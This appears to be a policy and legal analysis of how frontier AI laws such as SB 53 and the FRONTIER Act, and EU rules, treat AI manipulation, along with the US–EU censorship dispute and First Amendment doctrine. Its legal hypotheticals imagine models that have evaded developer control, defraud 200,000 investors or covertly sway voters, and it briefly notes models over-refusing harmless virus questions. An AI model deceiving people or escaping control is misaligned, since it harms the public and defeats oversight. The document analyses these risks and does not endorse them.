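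| Law or bill | Size of harm | Causes | Open-ended terms | Persuasion, elections or civil liberties in the risk definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Mass casualties or, for most causes, $500 million in damage | Weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, crimes with limited oversight | Yes: other grave harms of comparable severity | Not named |
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident | Weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, loss of control | No | Not named |
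| RAISE Act (final) and Illinois law | Closely follow SB 53 | Closely follow SB 53 | No | Not named |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | SB 53's figures, without the single-incident limit | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Only in the rule on reporting incidents | Not named |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | SB 53's figures, in a single incident; lost equity value does not count | As SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | No | Not named |
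| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (2025) | No minimum | Loss of control, weaponisation, threats to infrastructure and others | Yes | Civil liberties |

### The voter campaign under California law

The concealed operator who uses a frontier model to talk with two million voters does not create a catastrophic risk under SB 53. This is true even though the company that made the model meets the law's thresholds for computing power and revenue, the risk of such a campaign is foreseeable, and the model contributes materially by holding the conversations.

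The case does not meet the threshold for harm. Nobody dies or is injured, and a vote is not property. Someone might argue, for instance, that the new government's policies destroyed $2 billion in business assets, and some losses of this kind might count because SB 53 includes intangible property. But the developer would have to foresee how voters' changed opinions would lead to a particular election result, then to a policy and finally to the loss. It would also be hard to argue that the loss arose from a single incident.

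Even if a court accepted that argument, the case would fail because the harm would not have one of the causes the definition requires. The model does not help with a weapon or escape anyone's control. It may well act without meaningful oversight, since no human could read two million conversations, but persuading people to vote for a candidate is not a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. The exclusion for public information would also protect many of the true statements.

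If the campaign instead inflamed a dispute over the result and 60 people died in riots, the size requirement would be met. But the model's political messages would be a listed cause only if a court found that a human who sent them would have committed murder or assault, for example by deliberately encouraging the attacks. To bring political manipulation into the law, the legislature would therefore have to add a cause that covers it, even if it lowered the casualty threshold.

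SB 53 does little to protect elections, even when nobody's speech is involved. If an unsupervised model hacked voting machines and changed the result, the cyberattack would be one of the causes listed in the law. But it would not count as a catastrophe under the law unless it also killed or injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in property losses. Criminal laws would apply to anyone responsible for the hacking, but SB 53 would not require the developer to assess the risk to the election itself.

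Manipulation can fall under the law indirectly. For example, a head of government could cause thousands of deaths by ordering a military operation because a model flattered her. If the model had evaded its developer's control and was pursuing an aim of its own, its influence over her could be part of a catastrophic risk. If it was only telling her what she wanted to hear, probably none of the listed causes would apply. If she was the US president and the operation was lawful, the exclusion for federal activity could apply.

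### A billion-dollar fraud

Suppose that someone tells a model to raise money for a business and then leaves it to run by itself. The model invents an investment fund with false accounts and satisfied customers. It persuades 200,000 people to pay $6,000 each, and their $1.2 billion disappears:

200,000 × $6,000 = $1.2 billion

This case probably meets SB 53's definition. The money is property, the loss exceeds $1 billion, and nobody supervises the model. Under California law, theft by false pretences roughly means deliberately deceiving an owner into handing over property, which the model does with every investor. The exclusion for public information would not help the developer, because the model's lies were not already available elsewhere.

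The developer could still object that a model has no intentions and so cannot intend to defraud anyone. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because its test is whether the conduct would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human". A court could ask what a person who behaved as the model did would have intended. Forged bank statements would be strong evidence of deceit. But if the model had only made an arithmetic error and repeated it to investors, a human who did the same in good faith would not have committed theft, even if the investors lost a lot of money.

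The developer's better argument is that there were 200,000 incidents rather than one. The statute does not define "incident". One fund with one set of false accounts looks like a single scheme, and California's criminal courts have sometimes treated several takings under one plan as a single theft. But they developed that rule for different purposes, and many of the cases involved only one victim. If the model had invented a separate story for each investor, the single-incident requirement would be a serious obstacle. The June federal draft would have removed it.

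The answer also changes if the operator read and approved the model's messages, because the model would then have acted under human supervision and the same loss would fall outside this part of SB 53. The operator would have committed fraud, but the developer would not have to treat such frauds as a catastrophic risk. The legislature evidently wrote this clause for models that act on their own, not for every crime that AI makes easier. The Great American AI Act draft dealt with human fraudsters separately, by raising the maximum fines for AI-assisted mail and wire fraud to as much as $2 million in some cases.

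The fraud and the voter campaign can use the same techniques, with a model identifying what worries people, gaining their trust and giving them false information. SB 53 treats the two differently because defrauded investors lose money, which is property and can be counted. Deceiving 200,000 investors can therefore amount to a catastrophe, but deceiving as many voters cannot.

### How far the laws are neutral about speech

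SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July are speech-neutral in the sense that the harms they list do not include the effect of a model's words on people's opinions. The same is true of the June draft's definition of catastrophic risk and of New York's and Illinois's laws. The law firm Akerman writes that the Illinois law "does not tell developers what their models should say or do".

The laws still cover some of what a model says, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or the lies in the investment fraud. The content matters because of what someone can do with it or what it causes someone to hand over. A regulator has to decide whether a recipe would work or whether a statement about a fund was false, but not whether an argument about immigration was misleading. The exclusion for public information further limits what can be disputed.

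A neutral definition can still affect what models discuss. A company worried about biological weapons may train its model to refuse harmless questions about viruses, making it less useful to customers. SB 53 requires developers to publish any generally applicable restrictions on how people may use a model, which could include a ban on political campaigning. California neither requires nor forbids such a ban.

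SB 53 probably would not require a company to keep a promise to guard against manipulation either. It requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, but defines a framework as protocols for managing *catastrophic* risks. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, includes a capability level for harmful manipulation, but a commitment on manipulation may not be enforceable even if it appears in the same document as commitments that are.

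Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is harder to classify as speech-neutral. It refers to civil liberties without mentioning political opinions, and its sponsors may have been thinking of surveillance. But an evaluator could plausibly rely on that reference to examine a model's influence on voters.

### Why the laws leave manipulation out

The legislature's findings at the start of SB 53 refer to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and give AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. They do not mention manipulation or explain why the bill leaves it out.

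The findings also credit the advice of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities. A legislature could have applied each of these methods to manipulation. Legislators could also have drawn on the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, which listed manipulation of public opinion as a malicious use alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons.

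Newsom's veto message of September 2024 partly explains the omission of manipulation. In it, he listed threats to the democratic process, misinformation and deepfakes among the risks that other bills that year addressed. California had just passed several laws on deceptive election content. This suggests a division of labour in which election laws cover false political material and frontier AI laws cover physical and financial disasters. SB 1047 had already used a list of harms similar to SB 53's in 2024, so the omission cannot be explained by a federal judge's decision to strike down one of the election laws in August 2025, weeks before SB 53 passed.

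Federal sponsors have described their bills' coverage in similar terms. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, help with weapons and loss of control. The list confirms that the focus was deliberate, but it gives no reason against adding another priority.

Four reasons for the omission seem plausible, and the evidence for them varies.

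Free speech is the most obvious explanation for leaving out manipulation. Section 141 of the Great American AI Act draft would have ordered a study of "jawboning" that covered both the moderation of posts and the output of AI models. The draft defines jawboning to include official pressure on a company to "restrict, suppress, promote, or alter lawful expression". The sponsors were therefore worried about officials influencing the output of models, and a duty to reduce political manipulation could have given officials a way to do that. It is still an inference that this worry determined the definition of catastrophic risk. The worry also cannot be the whole explanation, because the same laws leave out a hacked election, which would raise no comparable free speech problem.

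Legislators may have left out manipulation because it is hard to measure, but companies' documents support this explanation better than legislators' own do. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for leaving persuasion out of its 2024 commitments. SB 53's findings describe companies' safety frameworks as an industry practice that the state wanted to make more consistent. If legislators started from what companies had already published, they would have found much more about weapons and cyberattacks than about manipulation. This is probably an important part of the explanation, but no finding in the law confirms it.

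The bill's sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, wrote that policy for such a transformative technology "can only be built to last if it’s written by both parties". Republicans and Democrats can agree that nobody should use a model to make a nerve agent, but they would find it much harder to agree on which political messages are manipulative. The sponsors may have left manipulation out of the bill to avoid that dispute, but this is also an inference, since their statement does not mention manipulation.

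Industry pressure affected other parts of these laws. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that New York dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 included annual outside audits starting in 2030, which the enacted law does not require. A later analysis said that the trade group TechNet and others would oppose the bill unless the legislature amended it. None of this shows that companies lobbied to remove manipulation, and they would have had little need to, since SB 1047 did not include it either.

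### Gradual harm and the case for narrow definitions

Critics can object that these laws cover only one kind of catastrophic risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weaken a society until it cannot recover from a shock. The disruptions she considers include manipulation and the loss of shared, reliable information. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make the related argument that people could lose influence over their economy, culture and governments as AI replaces human participation, without any single event that looks like a disaster.

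A law that measures harm per incident will not cover harm that builds up gradually. If a model caused $900 million in property damage every month for a year, the total would be $10.8 billion, but no single incident would reach California's threshold. Political harm is even harder to measure this way, because there may be no single moment when voters lose trust in an election. By the time researchers could show that a widely used assistant had changed a country's politics, the people who benefited might control the legislature responsible for responding.

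The usual reply is that a law must be specific to be enforceable. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint, in which several duties depend on an undefined "severe risk". The institute compares the blueprint with a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, even though a cyberattack is easier to identify than manipulation.

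Defenders also argue that a narrow law is better than the likely alternatives. The Institute for Law & AI, responding to critics of the RAISE Act, argued that if laws designed to prevent mass-casualty events fail, a worse law or no law is more likely to follow than a better one. Those critics were mainly concerned about state-level regulation, so the argument does not directly answer people who want the law to cover political harm. It partly applies to them, though, because a broader bill would have more opponents.

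The legislative record supports this reply, though not conclusively. Three states have enacted narrow definitions, while Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which included an open-ended category, and Congress has not passed Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which has a broader definition. But SB 1047 also imposed stricter duties than SB 53, and Newsom's main complaint was that it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how people used them. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would require government approval before release, which companies would resist under almost any definition. We therefore can't tell from these cases how much the breadth of the definitions mattered.

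International rules suggest that legislators are not limited to a choice between a narrow list of risks and no law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US and international rules for frontier models repeatedly use the same four measures: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The EU applies such measures to manipulation without requiring a minimum number of deaths. The trade-off is a vague definition and thresholds that companies choose themselves, which defenders of the American approach want to avoid.

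The argument for precision is stronger against catch-all terms such as "severe risk" than against specific additions. For example, a legislature could require developers to assess whether their models can hack election systems or direct voters to the wrong polling place. Investigators can check both without taking a political side. A duty to assess covert persuasion with true statements would be much harder to write, so the reasons for leaving it out are better.

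## The charge that EU digital rules are censorship

Since February 2025 the Trump administration and Republicans in Congress have accused the EU of using its digital rules to censor Americans. Most of their evidence concerns the Digital Services Act (DSA), but the AI Act gives model providers a similar duty to find and reduce risks to society. If the DSA's duty makes platforms suppress lawful opinions, a duty to reduce manipulation by AI models might make model providers do the same.

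### What US officials have said and done

Vice President JD Vance made the charge in two speeches. At an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, he criticised the DSA for "policing so-called misinformation", according to CBS News. Voice of America quotes him as saying that American AI "will not be co-opted into a tool for authoritarian censorship". Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, he said Europe's retreat from its own values worried him more than Russia or China did.

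One of Vance's examples in Munich was Romania. In December 2024, its Constitutional Court had annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services alleged that Russia had covertly supported the winner through a TikTok campaign. Vance argued that if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign digital advertising could destroy a democracy, it had not been very strong to begin with. His argument goes further than a complaint about censorship, because it implies that governments should not treat online persuasion as a grave danger.

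In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the US would refuse visas to foreign officials responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States. He wrote that foreign officials had acted against US companies and citizens "when they have no authority to do so" (Rubio, 2025, *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*).

On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five people under this policy. One was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who enforced the DSA. The others worked for groups that study or oppose hate and disinformation online: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German non-profit HateAid. Breton called the ban a "witch hunt" (Bahgat, 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner,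 others over social media rules*).

In July 2026, a federal judge suspended the visa policy, which the government had justified as a defence of free speech. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio* (2026), a preliminary ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that the policy probably burdens speech because of the speech's viewpoint, which would violate the First Amendment.

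The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan, meanwhile subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with European officials. It published two staff reports. *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (July 2025) argues that the DSA forces platforms to censor political speech worldwide. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (February 2026) says that the European Commission has been pressing platforms to do so for a decade. The Commission called the second report's allegations "nonsense", according to AFP's *EU rejects 'nonsense' censorship charge from Trump allies* (2026). In February 2026, the State Department was also preparing a website, freedom.gov, to help people get around European content restrictions.

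The administration has also made trade threats, some of which have little to do with speech. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law. *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) reports that Trump called the penalties illegal, spoke of a formal trade investigation and threatened tariffs. The complaint that the EU treats American companies unfairly is separate from the complaint that it censors them, and evidence for one does not support the other.

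Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Jordan will lose the committee chair and its subpoena power when the new Congress meets in January. *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?* (Jahangir and Jackson, 2026) reports that the chair will go to Jamie Raskin, who has persistently opposed Jordan's investigation. House Republicans have elected Jordan as their leader, so he will still have a platform. The president keeps his powers over trade, visas and foreign policy, and several of the Europeans quoted in both articles expect him to use them at least as aggressively as before.

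### What Articles 34 and 35 require

Article 34 of the DSA lists four categories of systemic risk that the largest platforms and search engines must cover in their yearly assessments:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

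Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds, such as changing a service's design, terms and conditions, recommendation system or content moderation. The company must pay particular attention to how these measures affect fundamental rights. The DSA allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for breaches.

The House committee's 2025 report overstates the law when it says that systemic risks are "defined to include" disinformation and misleading content, and that platforms ultimately have to remove whatever regulators put in those categories. The word "disinformation" appears in the recitals, which are not binding, but not in Article 34. Article 35 does not order companies to remove lawful posts. The report also quotes the recitals as referring to "hate speech", although recital 80 says "illegal hate speech",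 and it misquotes "civic discourse" as "civil discourse".

The committee is right, however, that the law covers lawful speech. Recital 84 asks companies to consider information that is "not illegal" but contributes to systemic risks, including misleading content. To address false claims before an election, a platform could label the posts or recommend them to fewer people. For someone trying to reach voters, losing most of an audience may be nearly as bad as having a post deleted.

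### What the fine against X was for

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, its first fine under the law. The Commission considered X's blue checkmark misleading, according to Bellissens (2026) in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Gript lists the other two breaches as a lack of transparency in X's advertising archive and a failure to give researchers access to public data.

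None of the three breaches involves X leaving up a post the Commission wanted removed. Rubio still described the decision as "censoring Americans", and the EU replied that the DSA has "nothing to do with censorship", according to The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Debate Behind a €120 Million Fine* (2026).

House Republicans argue that the stated breaches were a pretext for punishing X because it defends free speech. Jackson and Szóka (2026), in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*, dispute this reading of the decision, which the committee had obtained and published. The timing is also some evidence against it, since the Commission opened its formal investigation in December 2023, months before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. But X had already left the EU's code on disinformation by then, so the timing does not rule out a grudge over that.

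The decision also did not resolve the part of the Commission's investigation that covered how X handled illegal content and information manipulation, which fall under Articles 34 and 35. A decision on those points would be a much better test of the censorship charge.

X has appealed to the EU's General Court with the support of ADF International, a conservative legal group whose *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026) calls the DSA an online censorship law. The US government gave different reasons when it applied in September 2026 to intervene on X's side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission exceeded its territorial jurisdiction and ignored the legal separation between Musk and his companies. That separation affects how large a fine can be. The House committee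 says €120 million was slightly below the cap of 6 percent of annual turnover, which implies a turnover of just over €2 billion. If the Commission could count the turnover of everything Musk controls, the cap would be far higher.

### Whether EU rules cause the removal of lawful posts

Even if the X decision is not censorship, the law could still affect lawful speech through what companies do to avoid fines. The best evidence is an internal TikTok summary from March 2024, which describes changes to the company's rules as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new rules covered "misinformation that undermines public trust" and media presented out of context, which can include lawful and even accurate posts. The DSA also requires companies to explain their rules clearly, so some of the changes may only have been clarifications, but the document makes it hard to argue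 that the law has no effect on lawful speech.

The 2026 report also describes how, in December 2022, Commission staff asked platforms to explain in writing why an American documentary about vaccines was still available. YouTube replied that it had removed the film. This happened under the voluntary code on disinformation, before the DSA's duties applied, so it is better evidence of how the Commission behaves than of what the law requires.

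Some of the committee's other examples are weaker. The 2025 report presents a French police request about a satirical post on immigration as an example of how authorities use the DSA. But the request dates from June 2023, before the law's obligations became binding later that year, according to the same report. In another example, a Polish institute flagged a TikTok post that called electric cars neither ecological nor economical. The post is plainly political opinion, but the report's summary does not establish that TikTok removed it.

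The 2026 report says that pressure from the Commission led TikTok to treat statements such as "There are only two genders" as hate speech before Slovakia's 2023 election. But TikTok had listed misgendering in its hate-speech rules since February 2022, before the EU adopted the DSA. European pressure may have made TikTok stricter, but it did not create the policy.

In its reply to the 2025 report, the Commission said that platforms make more than 99 percent of their moderation decisions in the EU under their own terms and conditions. This shows that officials rarely order removals, but it does not refute the charge, because the committee argues that the Commission pressed companies to change those terms.

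Researchers at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reported in 2024 that between 87.5 and 99.7 percent of the deleted Facebook and YouTube comments they examined in France, Germany and Sweden were lawful, depending on the sample. But platforms and page owners also delete lawful comments for their own reasons, such as spam or rudeness. To measure the effect of the DSA, researchers would need to compare similar comments with and without the law.

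So EU rules have probably led platforms to restrict some lawful posts, though nobody has a good estimate of how many. Kaye (2026), an American law professor and former UN expert on freedom of expression, overstates the opposite case in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* by writing that "There is no censorship." That fairly describes the X decision, but it does not account for the vaccine film.

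### Whether the effects reach Americans

The committee argues that European rules affect Americans because most large platforms apply one set of rules worldwide. The TikTok changes support this, since they applied to its global guidelines. The 2025 report also cites a Commission workshop that May, where officials asked platforms how they should update their terms and conditions in light of the risks they had found.

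House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act* answers that the law does not require global changes and that companies can apply a rule in Europe alone. Meta has shown that this is possible in at least some cases. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, but kept it elsewhere.

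The DSA lets companies keep separate rules for Americans, but a single set is often cheaper, and the committee notes that separate rules require a platform to know where each user is. When a company chooses a global rule for these reasons, European law has influenced what Americans can post. It is more doubtful that this is an attack on American sovereignty, because large markets often affect products elsewhere, and a company that dislikes the result can pay for a regional version.

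The committee has better evidence that some European officials took an interest in American politics. In May 2024 Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, travelled to California to meet platforms. TikTok asked whether she wanted to discuss preparations only for European elections or for American ones too, and the Commission answered "both". The exchange does not show that she asked any platform to remove anything.

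### Whether officials use the rules to apply pressure

The strongest part of the charge is that officials use vague duties to get more than the law would let them demand openly. In August 2024, hours before Musk was to interview Trump on X, Breton, the commissioner responsible for enforcing the DSA, published a letter warning Musk about harmful content and saying he would make full use of the EU's "toolbox". The Commission said it had not approved the letter. The interview went ahead, and the Commission did not fine X over it, but a less defiant company might have cancelled after such a warning from its regulator.

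The documents also suggest that the EU's voluntary measures are not fully voluntary. In June 2023 Google staff wrote that they "[didn't] really have a choice" about joining EU initiatives on content. In 2024 the Commission published election guidelines for platforms, which it described as best practices. Prabhat Agarwal, who led DSA enforcement, told companies that any alternative had to be "equal or better". Regulators often use guidelines this way, which gives companies some freedom. But these guidelines cover disinformation, and the same official judges whether a company's alternative is good enough.

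Several groups with no sympathy for the Trump administration have raised similar concerns. When the European Parliament approved the DSA in 2022, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, warned that it gave government agencies too much power to flag and remove potentially illegal content. In October 2023, Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and other organisations criticised Breton for treating disinformation as illegal content in his letters to platforms about the war between Israel and Hamas. These groups generally support the DSA's rules on transparency and users' right to appeal, but object to how officials use the law.

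In *The Digital Services Act's Red Line* (2024), Martin Husovec, a law professor at the London School of Economics, distinguishes legitimate enforcement from censorship. He argues that the Commission may require measures that do not depend on a post's viewpoint, such as better tools for users or changes to a service's design. It may not use the risk duties to create new bans on lawful content, because only a legislature can create them. By this standard, the X fine is acceptable, but the request about the vaccine film is very hard to defend.

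Human Rights Watch's *Trump's Selective War on Censorship* (2026) defends the EU framework as an attempt to make platforms address illegal content. That describes much of the law, but the disputed provisions on elections and civic discourse also cover lawful content. A better defence is that formal enforcement has mostly avoided political opinion. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) describes a focus on children's safety and addictive design. Sarah K writes for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which has an interest in the dispute because its head is one of the five people the US barred.

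### Whether the AI Act does the same to models

US officials have said much less about the AI Act, and very little of that concerns censorship. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, reports that Vance criticised both the AI Act and the DSA in Paris. The passages on AI regulation that news organisations quoted were mostly about the danger of killing a new industry. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, but this was not part of the public argument about free speech.

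| Date | US statement or measure | EU rules it concerns | Does it accuse EU AI rules of censorship? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Vance in Paris | DSA, data protection law and, according to Nover, the AI Act | Only by implication |
| February 2025 | Vance in Munich | Online speech rules in general | No |
| April 2025 | US Mission's letter | AI code of practice | Not as reported |
| May and December 2025 | Visa policy and bans | Content moderation, chiefly under the DSA | No |
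| July 2025 | First House report | DSA and its codes | No |
| February 2026 | Second House report | DSA and its codes | No, but it objects to limits on AI-generated posts |
| July 2026 | Trump on the Google fine | Digital Markets Act | No |
| September 2026 | Application to intervene for X | DSA | No |

The second House report comes closest to addressing AI models. It objects to the Commission's election guidelines because they ask platforms to reduce the reach of AI-generated content that depicts disinformation. The objection concerns what platforms do with content after somebody posts it. The committee also subpoenaed OpenAI in November 2025, which suggests that Jordan saw chatbots as a possible next step.

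The AI Act gives officials no power to order a company to remove a particular answer. It has nothing like the DSA's system for reporting illegal posts, and the AI Office examines what a model can do rather than individual conversations. A DSA case about a post also involves a person whose words the platform has removed, whereas a user can still write a campaign message that a model declines to write.

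In other respects, the committee's concerns about the DSA do apply to AI models. Like the DSA's code on disinformation, the AI code is voluntary but counts as evidence of compliance, and its signatories meet in a taskforce. An official at such a meeting who wanted a model to avoid a political subject could cite the code's references to false and hateful content without issuing an order, and outsiders would find this pressure hard to discover.

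EU rules on AI could also affect other countries more than its rules on platforms do. A company can hide a post from Europeans alone or filter its chatbot only in Europe. But if it removes material from a model's training data or trains the model to refuse certain requests, the change affects every user of that model. A separate European model would cost much more than a separate set of moderation rules.

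No known enforcement of the AI Act has concerned political content. The AI Office's reported questions have been about security, loss of control and copyright. But enforcement began only a few months ago, so this is weak evidence about what the Office will do before a close election.

The DSA has come closer to regulating what models say about politics. In May 2024 the Commission demanded information from Microsoft about Bing's AI features, including their tendency to invent facts and the risk that they could mislead voters. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of Grok, the chatbot built into X, over sexualised images, some of which appeared to show child abuse. Jahangir reports in *EU Decision Behind €120M Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers* that Musk said officials were looking for an "excuse for censorship". Images of child abuse are illegal in the US too, so the Grok investigation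 is a poor example of political censorship.

Poland's response to Grok in July 2025 is a better example. After the chatbot insulted Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, the digital affairs minister said he would ask the Commission to investigate. He was acting partly because Grok had insulted the head of his own government. Grok had also produced antisemitic messages that week, so there were other reasons for concern, but the request shows how easily officials could combine such concerns with complaints about insults to politicians.

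Neither the committee nor the administration has produced an example of the AI Act censoring a model, so the claim that it does is a prediction. The code's vague wording and private meetings make the worry reasonable.

### The US government's own rules on what models say

While it criticised Europe, the Trump administration set its own standards for the political content of AI models. The order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

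The order criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and the American founders. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts, and a company that loses a contract for breaking them may have to pay for removing its model. Guidance in December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their buying policies.

Defenders of the order argue that it is not censorship because the government is only choosing what to buy. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and a company can sell a progressive or conservative chatbot to everyone else without being fined. This differs from the DSA, under which a platform that breaks the rules faces a penalty for how it treats its own users. A government department also has good reason to want accurate answers from its software, just as it can tell its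 staff not to campaign at work.

Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation reply that the government is a large customer, and that companies will change their models for everyone to keep it. The House committee makes much the same argument about European rules and global platforms. If that argument holds for TikTok, it should also hold for a company that trains one model for both federal agencies and the public. The order also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion, which makes it less neutral than the name of its principle suggests. A model that leaned towards the president's views would break the same rule, but officials who work for him enforce it.

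Trump's order of 11 December 2025 addresses a different issue, state AI laws. It created a task force at the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify any that force models to "alter their truthful outputs". It cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example, on the grounds that the law might push models to give false results. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers too burdensome.

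Supporters see this order as protection against censorship because it would stop states from telling companies what their models may say. Critics reply that federal officials first have to decide which outputs are truthful. They add that Colorado's law was meant to prevent unfair decisions about jobs or housing, which a statistically accurate model can still produce. The order's free-speech argument would be strong against a state law that banned a political claim, but it is weak against one that makes an employer check whether its software rejects qualified applicants because of their race.

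State officials have also pressured companies over what their chatbots say. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on opposing antisemitism. Bailey said he was investigating deceptive business practices, but the answers were opinions about a politician. The argument about government purchasing does not apply, because the companies were selling to the public rather than to Missouri. Bailey's demand is closer to the conduct the House committee condemns in Europe than anything the AI Office is known to have done.

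One provision of the federal purchasing order avoids some of these problems. Companies can show that they are open about a model's ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluation results. The EU code similarly requires signatories to tell the AI Office about a model's system prompt and intended behaviour. An official reading these disclosures can recognise an instruction to favour one party without deciding which party is right.

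## What free-speech law allows in the United States and Europe

American and European courts both protect political speech strongly, but they reason differently. A US court first decides what kind of rule it is reviewing, and that usually settles the case. A European court readily accepts that a rule limits speech, then asks whether the government has a good enough reason and has gone no further than necessary. European courts could therefore uphold a duty to reduce manipulation while US courts strike down the same duty in California.

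### How US courts classify a rule

The First Amendment binds governments, not companies. A company can choose to train its model to avoid politics, and a user who objects has no constitutional claim. The First Amendment does apply if a law or an official makes the company do it.

In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a rule is content-based if it applies because of the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed. The town let political signs stay up for months but allowed a small church's signs directing people to its services for only a few hours. The town lost even though nobody had shown that it disliked the church. A limit on loudspeakers at night is content-neutral because it applies whatever the speaker says, and courts review it less strictly. Rules that favour one side of a debate are viewpoint-based, and courts are most hostile to these.

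Content-based rules usually face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. Narrow tailoring normally means that no less restrictive measure would work. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) notes that laws rarely survive this test. In 1992, however, the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. In 2020, Minnesota's highest court upheld a ban on sharing intimate images without consent. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) attributes that result to careful drafting, since the law required intent, covered only private speech and exempted journalism.

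The government also needs evidence. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed correlation, not causation. Experiments on AI persuasion provide better evidence of causation because researchers randomly assigned people to conversations. But they measure changes in opinion, and a state would have to show that those changes lead to harm it may lawfully prevent.

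A court would accept protecting elections as a compelling interest, but it is much less likely to accept protecting voters from arguments. The Supreme Court came closest to this question in January 2025, when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The government had defended the law on two grounds, the collection of Americans' data and the danger that China would covertly manipulate what users saw. A lower court had accepted both, but the Supreme Court relied only on the first. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that one person may see editorial discretion in what another calls covert manipulation of content.

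### Lies and election deepfakes

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely said at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under a federal law against such lies, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck the law down six to three. Four of the six justices refused to recognise a general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. They feared that the government could use such an exception to list subjects on which it would punish lies, and they thought the normal remedy for a false statement was a true one. The other two applied a less strict test but warned that laws against political lies invite selective prosecution.

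The government can still punish lies that cause a legally recognised harm, such as fraud, defamation and perjury. Congress responded to *Alvarez* with a narrower law against lying about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. SB 53 similarly covers a model that cheats investors but not one that deceives voters. The government can probably also punish lies about the voting process, since the Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

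In 2024, California tested these limits with two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 restricted the distribution of deceptive media about candidates around elections, and AB 2655 required large platforms to act against such material. Christopher Kohls, who had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody campaign ad, challenged both laws, as did X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee.

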